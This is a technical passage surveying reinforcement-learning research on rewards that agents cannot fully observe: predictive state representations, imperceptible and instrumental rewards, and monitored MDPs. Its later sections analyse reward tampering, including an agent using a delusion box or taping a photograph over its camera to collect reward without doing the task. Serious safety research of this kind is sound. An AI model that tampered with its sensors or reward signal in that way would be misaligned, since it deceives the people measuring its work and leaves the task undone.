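A program that omits the wall then predicts every transition in the sample exactly and passes the test. A planner that uses this program drives right in every episode, gets stuck at the wall and loses almost all the reward it could have earned, whereas a planner with the correct rules goes left. Average accuracy hides the problem because the planner heads straight for the one place where the model is wrong. Aguilar Martín found that only about 2% of the planner's queries to the model fell in the region where the acceptance test could reliably have caught the error.

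An agent that kept learning would run into the wall on its first attempt and could add that experience to its data. In simple cases, that experience is often sufficient to learn the rule. When the sample included contact with a wall or a similar one-dimensional barrier, GPT-5.x wrote the exact rule in 105 of 111 attempts. When the barrier was a region in a plane, such as a disc, the language models recovered the rule in none of 156 attempts, even with contact in the samples.

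## Which rewards a predictive state can express

A predictive state representation (PSR) can mislead a planner even if all its predictions are right, whereas the program that left out the wall did so because some of its predictions were wrong. A PSR gives every sequence of observations the same probability as the POMDP it replaces, but Baisero and Amato proved that it cannot always express the POMDP's rewards.

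### The accuracy condition

In a POMDP, the designer attaches rewards to latent states. A PSR has no latent states, so its rewards have to depend on the agent's predictions. Baisero and Amato mostly consider rewards that are weighted sums of the core tests' probabilities, which keeps planning tractable.

Each core test $q_i$ has an *outcome vector* $u(q_i)$, which lists the probability that the test succeeds from each latent state. In the corridor, the outcome vector of "left, loading" has a 1 for the four states in the first two cells and a 0 for the other six. The rewards for an action $a$ form another vector of the same length, $R_a$. The *accuracy condition* is that for every action there are weights such that

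$$R_a = w_{a,1}\,u(q_1) + \cdots + w_{a,k}\,u(q_k)$$

If the condition holds, averaging both sides over the agent's belief turns each outcome vector into the probability of its test:

$$\sum_s b(s)R(s,a) = w_{a,1}\,p(q_1 \mid h) + \cdots + w_{a,k}\,p(q_k \mid h)$$

A reward fits the PSR if each core test can be given a fixed weight so that, in every latent state, the weighted sum of the tests' success probabilities equals the reward for that state. The agent can then work out its expected reward from its predictions alone.

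A PSR can express every reward if it has as many core tests as the POMDP has latent states. If it has fewer, there are some rewards it cannot express, even though a small number of core tests is usually considered an advantage. The POMDP can always express every reward that its PSR can.

Baisero and Amato present the condition as both necessary and sufficient, but their proof assumes only that the agent can reach every state, which is slightly too weak to prove necessity. Suppose a hidden fair coin, flipped at every step, decides whether the agent earns 1 or 0. No test reveals the coin, so the condition fails. Yet the expected reward is always 0.5, which a PSR can express. The condition is necessary if any two different reward vectors give different expected rewards under at least one belief the agent can reach. This holds in the corridor, where the agent can become certain of being in any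 of the ten states.

A more flexible function of the predictions would not always help. Baisero and Amato's counterexample is a POMDP with many states but only one observation. For instance, an agent might have a sensor that always gives the same reading and two actions, flipping a hidden switch and waiting. It earns 1 for waiting while the switch is on. Every test is certain to succeed, so the predictive state is always the number 1. Any function of that number, linear or not, gives waiting the same reward after every history. But the true reward depends on whether the agent has flipped the switch an odd or even number of times, which it could know by counting.

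### What happens to the corridor's reward

In the corridor, no test can distinguish a loaded agent from an unloaded one in the same cell. Each outcome vector therefore has the same entry for both, and so does every weighted sum of outcome vectors. The PSR can express any reward that depends only on the cell and the action, but it cannot express the true reward, which also depends on the load.

Baisero and Amato derive the closest reward that a PSR can express, measured by total squared error across the latent states. In the corridor, this is the average of the loaded and unloaded rewards in each cell.

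| State | True reward | Closest PSR reward |
|---|---|---|
| $U_1$, about to load | 1 | 0.5 |
| $L_1$, already loaded | 0 | 0.5 |
| $L_5$, about to unload | 1 | 0.5 |
| $U_5$, already unloaded | 0 | 0.5 |
| The six states in the middle cells | 0 | 0 |

The weights on the core tests, in the order listed earlier, are −0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5. (The weights printed in the paper have some signs reversed and would give −0.5 at the unloading end.) If the agent is equally likely to be in any of the ten states, the core probabilities are 0.4, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, and the weights give an expected reward of 0.2, which is correct because two of the ten states pay 1. The error appears once the agent has reached an end and its history determines the load.

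The true reward requires the agent to alternate between loading and unloading, but the approximate reward does not. Under the approximate reward, an agent that stays at one end and pushes against the wall earns 0.5 at every step, for a discounted return of 0.5/(1 − 0.95) = 10. Shuttling earns 0.5 only on every fourth step, for a return of about 2.70, so the best plan is to walk to one end and stay there.

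Different weights would not solve the problem, because for any reward the PSR can express, some optimal policy depends only on the predictive state. Once the agent knows its cell, such a policy always moves the same way from the middle cell, so it can't keep travelling in both directions. A PSR reward could at best make shuttling tie with a policy that stops making deliveries.

### How often the condition fails

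Baisero and Amato checked 63 small POMDPs from the research literature, 60 of them from a repository kept by Anthony Cassandra. Eight of the 63, about 13%, failed the condition. Two of the eight, the corridor and a problem called heaven/hell, came from outside the repository, so the rate within it was 6 in 60. In the problems that failed, the biggest error for a single state was between 50% and 133% of the largest reward in the problem.

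The researchers could compute optimal plans in reasonable time for six of the eight. They ran each policy for 1,000 episodes of 100 steps and scored it with both the true reward and the PSR's approximation.

| Problem | Random policy, true return | Optimal policy, true return | PSR policy, true return | Optimal policy, PSR's score | PSR policy, PSR's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 1.2 | 4.5 | 0.6 | 2.6 | 9.1 |
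| Heaven/hell | 0.0 | 1.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Paint | −4.2 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| Parr | 4.3 | 7.1 | 6.5 | 3.6 | 6.3 |
| Stand-tiger | −122.3 | 49.2 | 0.0 | −151.1 | 0.0 |
| Line4-2goals | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

In the corridor, the PSR policy does worse than moving at random, because a random agent sometimes wanders from one end to the other. The PSR policy's figures match those of always going left, which would earn about 0.63 under the true reward and 9.1 under the approximation. In heaven/hell, one exit is good and the other bad, and the agent has to find out which. The approximate reward gives every policy a return of zero, so the agent has no reason to prefer the good exit.

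Baisero and Amato call the resulting policies catastrophically suboptimal, which is fair for four of the six problems. In Parr, however, the loss is small, and in Line4-2goals every policy they tried performs equally well. The repository is also not a random sample of real tasks, but the survey is still good evidence that the problem occurs in tasks that nobody designed to expose it.

### Making reward an observation

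An older approach avoids the problem by letting the agent observe its reward. In *Planning with Predictive State Representations* (James, Singh and Littman, 2004), each step of a test specifies a reward as well as an observation. The PSR then predicts the probability of each possible reward. Multiplying each reward by its probability and adding the results gives the expected reward, which is a weighted sum of the core probabilities.

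In the corridor, "left, reward 1, travel" succeeds from $L_5$ but not from $U_5$. Longer tests identify each of the other states, so the PSR now needs ten core tests and can express any reward. James and colleagues tried this kind of PSR on nine standard problems, including two of the eight that fail the condition without observed rewards, one of which is Paint. In those two, they found as many core tests as latent states.

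The drawback is that the agent must receive its reward whenever it acts. Baisero and Amato point out that this can change the task, because the agent can use its rewards to infer the hidden state. Izadi and Precup (2005) treat this as an advantage in *Using Rewards for Belief State Updates in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*. They found that including rewards in the belief update could speed up planning and improve the resulting policies. That is a good reason to use rewards if they will be available when the agent acts, but an agent that relies on them would do worse without them.

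Many researchers adopt this solution without discussing it. *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (2024) notes that work on learning in POMDPs always implicitly assumes that observations include rewards. *An Empirical Study on the Power of Future Prediction* (2024) defines a PSR with a function that computes the reward from the current observation. The text-game world model in *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026) predicts reward only where the game reports it in the text, such as by printing a score.

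### Reward-predictive states

Baisero and Amato's own solution, the *reward-predictive state representation* (R-PSR), keeps reward out of the agent's observations. It replaces tests with *intents*. An intent is a test $q$ followed by one more action $z$, and its value is the probability that the test succeeds multiplied by the expected reward for the last action:

$$r(qz \mid h) = p(q \mid h)\,R(hq, z)$$

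The value of an intent with an empty test is the expected immediate reward for its action. To recover ordinary test probabilities, Baisero and Amato add an imaginary action that always earns a reward of 1 and that the agent can never take. The value of an intent that ends in this action equals the probability of its test, so one list of numbers can predict both observations and rewards.

A PSR assigns the same state to a loaded and an unloaded agent in the corridor's fourth cell, but the two now have different states. The intent "right, unloading, then right" is worth 1 for the loaded agent, which will drop off its item, and 0 for the unloaded one.

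An R-PSR otherwise works much like a PSR. The agent needs only a set of core intents, which never outnumber the latent states, and updates their values from its latest action and observation. The corridor requires nine core intents, compared with five core tests in the original PSR. In all six problems for which Baisero and Amato computed plans, R-PSR policies earned essentially the same return as the optimal POMDP policies.

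Baisero and Amato say that an R-PSR remains grounded in quantities that are not latent. This is true during training, when somebody supplies the rewards, but once the agent is in use, some of the numbers in its state predict rewards it never receives. By Sutton's standard, the agent can no longer verify these predictions, and if the gripper starts dropping items, it will go on predicting rewards for deliveries that don't happen. The extra predictions also serve only one reward function, so a designer who later wants to reward some other hidden fact may have to find new core intents. Baisero and Amato left finding core intents from experience to future work.

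### A fact about the past

More data or a better learning algorithm would not help a PSR express the corridor's reward, because the load is fixed by the past and affects no later observation. Testing an agent on goals about future observations would not reveal this limitation. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) considers agents that bet on the outcomes of tests, and proves that an agent with low average regret on suitable bets must have a memory that separates histories with different predictive states. Even-money bets do not generally reveal the probabilities of those outcomes, but offering the same bet at many thresholds does. None of these bets would require the corridor agent to remember its load, because the odds are the same whatever the load is.

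A designer can also record the relevant part of the past separately. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (2024) describes a *reward machine* as a small automaton that changes state when certain events occur and assigns a reward to each change. The corridor needs a machine with two states, "go to load" and "go to unload", which gives a reward of 1 each time the agent reaches the end named by the current state. The agent's cell and the machine's state are together enough to choose the right move. However, the designer has to know in advance which events matter. This machine also counts visits rather than items, so it would still reward an agent whose gripper had dropped everything on the way.

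### Whether a reward-trained latent would keep the load

In *Bridging State and History Representations*, Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024) compare what different kinds of learned state must retain if the agent cannot see its reward while acting. If an agent computes optimal action values from a latent state, two histories can share that latent state only if every action has the same value after both. In the corridor's middle cell, going right has a value of about 4.87 for a loaded agent and 4.39 for an unloaded one, and these values are swapped for going left. A latent state that merged the loaded and unloaded cases would give wrong values, so the latent state must record whether the agent is loaded.

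Ni and colleagues also prove that if such a latent state can predict its own next value, it already contains the expected reward:

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid h,a] = Q(z,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'} Q(z',a')\big]$$

For a loaded agent that steps left from the unloading end, this gives 5.39 − 0.95 × 4.62 ≈ 1. For an unloaded agent, it gives 4.39 − 4.39 = 0. According to Ni and colleagues, MuZero trains its latent state to support both optimal values and reward predictions, so the latent state of an ideally trained MuZero would also encode whether the agent is loaded.

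Training may not achieve this in practice. In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) trained recurrent networks to predict action values without giving them rewards as input. In one task, an agent sees at the start of a long passage whether a treasure lies up or down at the far end, and must remember this until it arrives. This differs from the load example because the agent could go back and look again, so a PSR would also keep the hint. But these networks were trained only on value, so they could learn to store the hint only through its effect on reward.

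The researchers measured how much information each network's memory carried about the correct belief. In a passage of length 50, a perfect memory would carry about 6.7 bits. The best networks reached about 6.5 bits, and none with less than 5 achieved the maximum return. The LSTM, a common architecture, struggled to learn the task, and at length 100 the GRU, another architecture, did too. The agents' random moves favoured going down the passage, which helped them explore.

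Lambrechts and colleagues then added hidden variables that were irrelevant to reward, along with noisy observations of them. During training, the amount of information about these variables in the networks' memories fell, even though the variables affected future observations. A value-trained corridor agent would probably discard the colour of its item in the same way. If the designer later decided to reward only red items, the agent would remember that it was carrying an item but not whether the item was red.

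## Rewards defined by experiments the agent could perform

A designer who knows how the corridor's load works can write it into the agent's model and reward deliveries. An agent that has to learn its own model may have nothing to learn from if the reward affects no observation. Kosoy (2019), in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, looks for rewards that an agent can learn to pursue without perceiving them. People have goals like this too. For example, someone in Dominica who donates to a malaria charity may save a life in Africa and never see the result.

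### Two hypotheses that no observation can separate

In Kosoy's example, an agent starts in a state worth 1/2 and at every step takes one of two actions, *a* or *b*. One action always leads to a state worth 1 and the other to a state worth 0, but the agent doesn't know which is which. It gets the same observation in every state and never sees its reward. Every mistake is reversible, yet the agent can never learn which action to take.

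With a discount factor of 0.95, an agent that knew the right action would earn 0.5 + 0.95/(1 − 0.95) = 19.5. An agent that considers both hypotheses equally likely expects to earn 10 whatever it does. The difference of 9.5 is its *regret*, the average shortfall compared with an agent that knows the true environment from the start.

The agent has failed to learn, but it can still represent its goal. If a Bayesian agent starts out 70% confident that *a* leads to the good state, it will always take *a* and expect 0.5 + 0.7 × 19 = 13.8, the best possible with that information. Its confidence will remain at 70%. A corridor agent with a PSR has the opposite problem, because its history reveals the load but its predictive state cannot record it.

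Replacing the hidden reward with its expected value given the history leaves the expected return of every policy unchanged, but Kosoy points out that it changes the regret. At even odds, the expected reward is 1/2 at every step, even for the agent that knows the truth, so the regret drops to 0 and no longer reflects the failure.

Kosoy objects that the example rewards a difference no experiment could detect. It is like caring whether a Flying Spaghetti Monster exists when the world behaves the same either way. She proposes defining rewards by how the environment would respond to the agent, instead of by labels in a model.

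### Instrumental states

An *instrumental state* is a complete account of how the environment would respond to the agent's future actions. A one-step instrumental state gives the probability of each observation after each action. A two-step instrumental state also gives the one-step state that follows each of those observations, and the full instrumental state extends this to any number of steps. In PSR terms, the full state is a whole row of the system-dynamics matrix. The corridor states $L_3$ and $U_3$ are observationally equivalent, so they share one instrumental state.

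An *instrumental reward function* $R$ gives each instrumental state a number. It must be *affine*, meaning that for any two instrumental states and any probability $p$,

$$R\big(p\,\theta + (1-p)\,\theta'\big) = p\,R(\theta) + (1-p)\,R(\theta')$$

Suppose a box has two buttons, and the agent can press only one of them, once. In one lottery, a coin toss decides whether both buttons light a lamp or neither does. In another, it decides whether only the left button lights the lamp or only the right one does. Each button has a 1/2 chance of working in either lottery, so the agent can't tell the lotteries apart with one press. A reward that depends only on observable behaviour must therefore assign them the same value.

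The reward "1 if exactly one button works" breaks this rule because its average is 0 for one lottery and 1 for the other. The reward "half a point for each working button" satisfies it because its average is 1/2 for both. Kosoy relies here on the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, by which anyone with consistent preferences values a lottery at the average value of its outcomes.

The function must also be continuous, so events in the very distant future must have almost no effect on its value. This rules out "1 if the lamp ever lights, 0 otherwise", because an agent that had seen no light could never report a 0 when the lamp might still light later.

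If a system has finitely many core tests, its instrumental rewards are exactly the weighted sums of the core tests' probabilities. Instrumental rewards therefore can't express the corridor's deliveries either.

### The experiment theorem

Kosoy also gives a second definition that starts from experiments. An experiment is a policy $\pi$ that is certain to stop eventually in any environment, together with a bounded score $r(h)$ for each record $h$ of actions and observations it might produce. Her theorem says that the two definitions agree. The average score of any such experiment is an instrumental reward, and for every instrumental reward with values between 0 and 1 there is an experiment with scores between −2 and 2 such that

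$$R(\mu) = \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \mu\pi}\big[r(h)\big]$$

Here $\mu$ is the instrumental state when the experiment begins. The score is thus an *unbiased* estimate of the reward, meaning it is right on average, though a single run may be far off.

Suppose a working left button is worth 0.8 and a working right button 0.2. The agent can press the left button with probability 0.8 and the right one with probability 0.2, and score 1 if the lamp lights. If only the left button works, the average score is 0.8, which is what that button is worth. At every step, Kosoy's proof likewise chooses actions at random in proportion to how much they matter to the reward. When the reward depends on an unlimited future, the proof breaks it into a series of ever smaller corrections, each measurable by a finite experiment, and picks one at random.

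An agent with an instrumental reward can therefore check its goal much as it would check its knowledge under Sutton's verification principle. But the experiment measures the state that existed when it began, and running it may destroy that state.

### Paperclips behind a shutter

Kosoy illustrates this with an agent that wants paperclips and has a closed box containing scrap metal. Levers outside the box control mechanical arms that can bend the metal, but a few mice inside keep disturbing the work. The sounds from the box give only partial evidence of what is happening inside. The agent can open a shutter and look through a window, but opening it makes the arms thrash and ruins whatever they have made.

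The natural instrumental reward is the probability that the agent would see a paperclip if it opened the shutter now. Suppose two lever sequences each take ten steps, and one leaves a paperclip 80% of the time and the other 50%. The agent can run each sequence 20 times and open the shutter after each run. This takes 440 steps, and the agent loses every paperclip it makes, but it probably learns which sequence is better. It can then run that sequence once more and leave the shutter closed. If the mice leave the metal alone, it expects a reward of about 0.8 per step from then on, even though it never checks for the paperclip.

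An agent rewarded for seeing paperclips would have to look for them after every run. It would earn about 0.8 every 11 steps, or 0.07 per step, and looking at the paperclips would destroy them.

The mice make the experiments harder to design. If the agent looks straight after a run, it learns whether the sequence works but not how long a paperclip lasts. To learn that, it also has to wait before opening the shutter on some trials.

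### Rewards that also depend on history

Kosoy calls a reward *semi-instrumental* if it depends on both the history and the instrumental state. For each history $h$, the function $R(h,\mu)$ must be continuous and affine in $\mu$, so each history has its own experiment. The agent now needs a good memory, because if it forgets its history, it may never be able to estimate the reward again.

This is enough to express the corridor's reward. An action at either end earns 1 if the agent's previous end reading came from the other end, and 0 if it came from the same end.

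| Readings so far | Next action earns | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| loading, travel, travel, travel, unloading | 1 | The agent drops off an item |
| loading, travel, travel, travel, unloading, unloading | 0 | The agent has nothing left to drop |
| loading, travel, loading | 0 | The agent is already carrying an item |
| unloading, travel, travel, travel, loading | 1 | The agent picks up an item |

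Until the agent first gets a reading at an end, its history may not determine whether it is loaded. For the first action at an end, the reward function can use the expected reward under the agent's belief, which gives every policy the correct expected return. Like the reward machine for the same task, this function counts trips, not items.

Kosoy prefers the narrower class because every policy maximises some semi-instrumental reward, so these rewards can make any behaviour look purposeful. For example, a robot that spins in place maximises a reward of one point for each step it spends spinning. This is a good reason not to use semi-instrumental rewards to define goal-directed behaviour, but it matters much less to a designer who already knows that the goal is deliveries.

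### How fast an agent can learn its reward

Kosoy proves that an agent can learn to pursue such rewards in a simpler setting, where it sees the state but doesn't know what the state means. Her example is a robot that sorts gold and silver balls by weight. It can see which balls are gold, but it has to weigh some to find out which metal is heavier.

The algorithm in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* keeps a probability for each hypothesis about the environment. It draws one hypothesis according to those probabilities, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then runs the reward experiment before drawing again. As the discount factor $\gamma$ approaches 1, the average regret per step falls to zero at least roughly as fast as the cube root of $1-\gamma$. In the example with actions *a* and *b* and even odds, the average regret would instead approach 1/2.

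Having to run experiments makes the guarantee noticeably weaker, because the bound shrinks as the cube root of $1-\gamma$ rather than the square root, as it does for rewards the agent perceives. If $1-\gamma$ becomes 1,000 times smaller, the square root shrinks by a factor of about 32 and the cube root by a factor of only 10. The cube-root bound also requires that the experiments finish within a limited average time and that the agent can recover from any mistake.

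### Death, self-sacrifice and traps

The framework assumes that actions and observations continue forever, so it does not naturally represent the agent's own death. One could add a special observation that the agent receives at every step after it dies and never before, but all deaths would then be the same instrumental state and have the same reward.

Kosoy gives the example of a bodyguard robot that can save someone only by blocking bullets with its own body. The reward for being dead can't depend on whether that person survived, so it gives the robot no reason to prefer a sacrifice that works to one that doesn't. A semi-instrumental reward could depend on what the robot saw before it died, but not on whether the person then got away. Kosoy also considers an agent that expects to keep observing the world after death as a "ghost" whose actions have no effect, but thinks this is too fragile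 to guarantee sensible behaviour.

Death is usually also a *trap*, meaning an irreversible loss, and the regret bound assumes there are no traps. Kosoy describes two ways to allow for them. A designer could give up the guarantee of learning and return to an ordinary POMDP, with many "dead" states that look alike but have different rewards. This permits self-sacrifice but brings back rewards that no agent can learn. Alternatively, the agent could consult an advisor who knows where the traps are and what should happen after the agent's death. Kosoy considers a regret bound plausible for the second approach but leaves the proof to future work.

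### Rewards that are only sometimes visible

In many practical tasks the agent receives the reward as a signal, but sometimes it doesn't. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a household robot whose owner scolds it for spilling water. A spill is just as bad when the owner is out and nobody scolds the robot, so the robot should not treat the absence of scolding as approval.

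A *monitored MDP* consists of an environment and a *monitor*. The environment produces a reward at every step, and the monitor shows the agent either that reward or the symbol ⊥ ("not observed"). The monitor has its own states and actions, so the agent might, for example, switch on a camera. It also has its own reward, which is often negative. The agent's goal is to maximise the sum of the environment's and the monitor's rewards, including environment rewards it doesn't see. Unlike in a POMDP, the agent sees the full state in the basic version.

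Treating ⊥ as zero can make an agent badly misjudge its total reward. Suppose a round trip between A and B earns 2 on one leg and −10 on the other. An agent that asks for monitoring only on the leg that earns 2 would value the trip at 2, when it actually loses 8.

Parisi and colleagues compared five ways of handling hidden rewards on a nine-cell grid, where reaching the goal earned a reward of 1. In the *simple* task, the agent could choose to see a reward, and received −0.2 each time it did. The *penalty* task added cells with a reward of −10. In the *button* task, the agent had to switch monitoring on or off by pressing a button in one of the cells, and received −0.2 per step while monitoring was on. Each method learned the same policy in all 100 runs.

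| How the agent handles a hidden reward | Simple | Penalty | Button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts it as 0 | fails | fails | fails |
| Skips the update | fails | fails | fails |
| Learns separate values for task and monitor, and maximises their sum | optimal | optimal | fails |
| Learns separate values, and chooses the task action first | optimal | optimal | fails |
| Predicts it from rewards seen earlier | optimal | optimal | optimal |

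The agent that counted hidden rewards as 0 walked over the penalty cells with monitoring off. The agent that skipped updates when the reward was hidden never learned what to do without monitoring, so it kept monitoring and losing reward for it. The successful agent learned a *reward model*, a table of the average reward it had seen for each state and action in the environment, so it could monitor at first and then stop.

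Parisi and colleagues prove that this method finds an optimal policy if the agent can keep returning to every state, can see every reward in at least some circumstances, and never receives a false reward from the monitor. An agent that always sees its rewards learns faster, and was up to twice as fast when the rewards were noisy.

### Finding the rewards

An agent needs a good way to explore before it can build a reward model. Many exploration methods rely on optimism, meaning that the agent assumes anything untried is excellent, tries it, and corrects its estimate. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) shows how this fails when rewards are hidden. In its example, an agent starts near a small coin, with a large coin at the far end of a corridor. It sees what a coin is worth only if it has first pressed a button, which incurs a penalty. An optimistic agent takes the nearer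 coin without pressing the button and sees no reward, so it has no reason to lower its estimate and keeps going back to the small coin forever.

Their alternative sends the agent to the state-action pair it has tried least often, unless it has tried every pair often enough for the time elapsed. To reach these pairs, the agent learns a successor representation for each one. These predictions don't depend on reward, so hidden rewards can't distort them.

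The researchers tested this on several small environments with monitors of increasing difficulty, from one that hid non-zero rewards half the time to one that revealed them only after a correct sequence of penalized actions. Across 100 runs of each, only their method found the optimal policy in the vast majority of runs for every environment and monitor. Optimism was the best strategy when the environment was deterministic and every reward was visible, but even hiding rewards at random made it fail.

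### When some rewards never appear

If the monitor never reveals some rewards, the agent may face the same problem as in Kosoy's example: several possible environments look identical, and no policy is best in all of them. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025), the agent assumes the worst about any reward it has never seen. This alone would discourage exploration, so the algorithm also sets aside some episodes just for trying to reveal hidden rewards, and makes these rarer over time.

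With high probability, the agent provably acts close to the best policy for the worst case on all but a limited number of steps. This limit doubles if the rewards that are hardest to see appear half as often. The algorithm beat the method from *Beyond Optimism* on 43 of 48 benchmark tasks and matched it on the other five. In one task where the monitor worked only 5% of the time, telling the agent in advance how the monitor behaved cut learning time by about 30%.

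That task and its easier version also contained cells whose reward was never visible. The new agent learned to avoid them, while the older one kept visiting them. The new agent's pessimistic assumption happened to be right, because the hidden rewards were −10, the worst possible. It would have avoided those cells even if their rewards had been high. Kazemipour and colleagues note that the older method would also have learned to avoid them eventually if it had started with pessimistic estimates, so its poor result is partly due to its starting values.

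An agent can also infer unseen rewards from similar ones it has seen. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, replaced the table of rewards with a neural network and trained an agent to water plants in a room. The agent saw its rewards only in the left half, yet it watered the plants about equally well in both halves. This task has no solution without assumptions about how the two halves are related, because leaving the plants on the right dry might have earned more reward.

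In the next experiment, the right half of the room had cacti. Watering a cactus lost the agent a point, but the agent never saw the loss. It watered the cacti about as often as the plants, even though they looked different to it. The network had been right about the right half earlier only because the plants there were like those on the left.

To make the agent more cautious, Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500 reward models from different starting points. The models' predictions tend to differ in situations missing from the training data. The agent repeatedly drew ten of the models and improved its policy against the one that predicted the worst result. They tested this in a garden where the agent had seen the rewards for watering ordinary plants and cacti, but not for several new kinds of plant in the unmonitored half. It watered one new kind about 0.8 times per episode, compared with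 4.0 for an agent with a single reward model, though the 4.0 figure varied widely between runs. It also watered the ordinary plants 16% to 29% more often. However, if the new kind had needed water, the cautious agent would have neglected it.

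## What each kind of agent pursues when its sensors mislead it

The gardening agent watered cacti because it never saw the penalty. A different problem arises when an agent sees its reward at every step but can interfere with the sensor that determines that reward. For example, a designer might want a robot to keep a playroom tidy. Tidying the room takes the robot ten steps, but it could tape a photograph of the tidy room in front of its camera in one step.

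Which option the robot prefers depends on whether its goal refers to the camera image, the room itself or a prediction. For now, we assume that the robot knows what each option leads to, plans well, and pursues exactly the goal its designer gave it.

### Reward for the camera image

Suppose the robot earns 1 on every step when its camera shows a tidy room, and its discount factor is 0.95. If it tidies the room and the room stays tidy, the rewards begin after ten steps, for a return of $0.95^{10}/(1-0.95) \approx 12$. If it uses the photograph, they begin after one step, for a return of 19, so it chooses the photograph. The difference grows if children keep undoing the robot's work, because the photograph always shows a tidy room.

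Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), analyse this kind of choice with a *delusion box*, a device that lets an agent rewrite its observations before it receives them. An agent whose reward is part of its observation can use the box to set its reward to the maximum of 1. If it expects an average reward of $\bar r$ without the box, it will use the box once it assigns a probability above $1/(2-\bar r)$ to the box working, and possibly sooner. For an average reward of 0.6, this threshold is about 71%.

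An agent with a one-time goal needs much less confidence to choose the photograph. Suppose its goal is to see a tidy room once, and each step of delay halves the value of doing so. Tidying takes ten steps, so it is worth $2^{-10}$. The photograph takes one step, so it is worth $2^{-1}$ times the probability that it works. The agent will choose the photograph if that probability is above 1 in 512.

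Ring and Orseau's agent that tries to predict its observations correctly would also use the box, because the box can make those observations perfectly predictable. Only their knowledge-seeking agent, which looks for observations it cannot predict, avoids constant use of the box. It would learn nothing from a photograph it put up itself, but it would have no particular reason to tidy the room either.

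The photograph gets in the way if the robot needs its camera for something else, such as finding its charger. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) points out that this makes tampering less attractive when an agent and its reward function share a sensor. If the reward depends on a separate ceiling camera, the robot can cover that camera and still see.

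The robot's preference for the photograph also depends on its reward being computed from the latest image alone. A reward computed from the whole history can reflect how the tidy view came about. Everitt and colleagues show that if some deterministic policy reliably does the task, there is a reward function that rewards the agent only while it follows that policy, so taping up a photograph would end the reward. They acknowledge that a designer who knew such a policy could usually program it directly. A more practical reward function might detect signs of tampering, such as a view that stays the same when the robot turns around.

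### Utility over the state of the room

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) instead proposes an agent that learns a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then calculates utility from variables in that model. Hibbard compares this with his concern for his dogs, which he believes are resting happily in the kitchen although he can't see or hear them. Watching a film changes what he sees but not his beliefs about the dogs.

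In one of his examples, a switch takes a new random value every four steps, and the agent gets a utility of 1 whenever it correctly guesses the switch's next value. With a working sensor, it is always right on three steps out of four and right half the time on the other, for an average of 0.875. The agent can also set its own sensor reading, but this lowers its average to 0.5, because its utility depends on the switch and it no longer has accurate readings. If its utility depended on matching the reading instead, it could set the reading to its own guess and get 1 every time.

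The agent can find out by experiment that the switch and the reading are different things. If it overrides the reading for a step or two and then stops, the reading returns to its old value, so something else must have stored that value.

By the same reasoning, a robot with a utility function over the room prefers to tidy, because the photograph leaves the toys on the floor and makes it harder to see when the room needs attention. Hibbard notes that in a deterministic environment, an agent with an accurate model no longer needs to observe. If the robot could predict the room perfectly, the second reason would disappear, but it would still gain nothing from the photograph.

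This conclusion requires the model to represent the photograph separately from the room. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 10% chance that the room is tidy, and its camera is right 95% of the time. If its model includes the photograph, seeing a tidy image leaves the probability at 10%. If the model leaves out the photograph and counts each image as independent evidence, one tidy image raises the probability to 68% and a second raises it to 98%. A learned model could then predict that taping up the photograph tidies the room very quickly. The robot would prefer the photograph even though its utility function refers to the room.

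As with the corridor's load, training on observations alone teaches this distinction only if it affects what the robot will later see. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that pushes diamonds into a goal area. Each visit to a certain square adds a fake diamond to its view, up to four, and a fifth visit clears them all. Because the fake diamonds can disappear, an accurate predictor has to track where the real ones are. The playroom photograph might likewise fall off. If it could never come off and the robot had no other sensor, a tidy and an untidy room would be observationally equivalent from then on.

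The utility function must also ignore the condition of the reward sensor. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) divide a state into the condition of the world and the condition of the agent's reward sensor. They prove that an agent has no incentive to tamper with the sensor if its utility depends only on the world. A utility function over the full state could instead equal the sensor's reading, and an agent that maximised it would tamper. If the sensor's condition can change utility by at most $\varepsilon$, it can change an action's expected utility by at most $\varepsilon$, so a small dependence on the sensor creates only a small incentive to tamper.

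### Value models and predictive goals

With a MuZero-style model, the robot's preference depends on the source of its training reward. If a program calculated the reward from the camera image, an accurate model would predict a value of 19 for the photograph and 12 for tidying, and the robot would choose the photograph. Training also does not require the model to distinguish the photograph from a room that stays tidy, since both give a reward of 1 at every later step. If the latent state is the same for both, a designer cannot later use it to define a goal that favours the real room.

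If a person came in to score the room, the photograph would earn no reward. The model would need to distinguish a tidy room from a photograph of one, and the robot would prefer to tidy unless it could mislead the person too. In both cases the robot needs relevant experience. If it never tried the photograph in training, its estimate of the photograph's value is a guess. He and colleagues found that MuZero's models were less accurate for actions the agent seldom took.

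When a robot's goal is a general value function, what it pursues depends heavily on the cumulant. If the cumulant is "the camera shows a tidy room", the robot prefers the photograph, as before. But the designer could instead base the goal on the question "If I took down anything in front of the lens and looked around, would I see a tidy room?" The photograph does not change the answer. Like one of Kosoy's instrumental rewards, this goal refers to an experiment that the robot could perform. It still depends on a sensor, so the robot could satisfy it by putting the picture somewhere the experiment does not check, such as inside the camera.

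The designer also has to specify whether the robot should maximise the true answer or its own estimate. Suppose the question is how far the robot could roll across the floor before bumping into a toy. The photograph doesn't move any toys, so the true answer stays the same. But if the robot estimates the distance from camera images, the photograph will raise its estimate. A robot that maximised the estimate would prefer the photograph, at least until it rolled into a toy and corrected itself.

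| Goal or model | Preferred option | Main assumptions |
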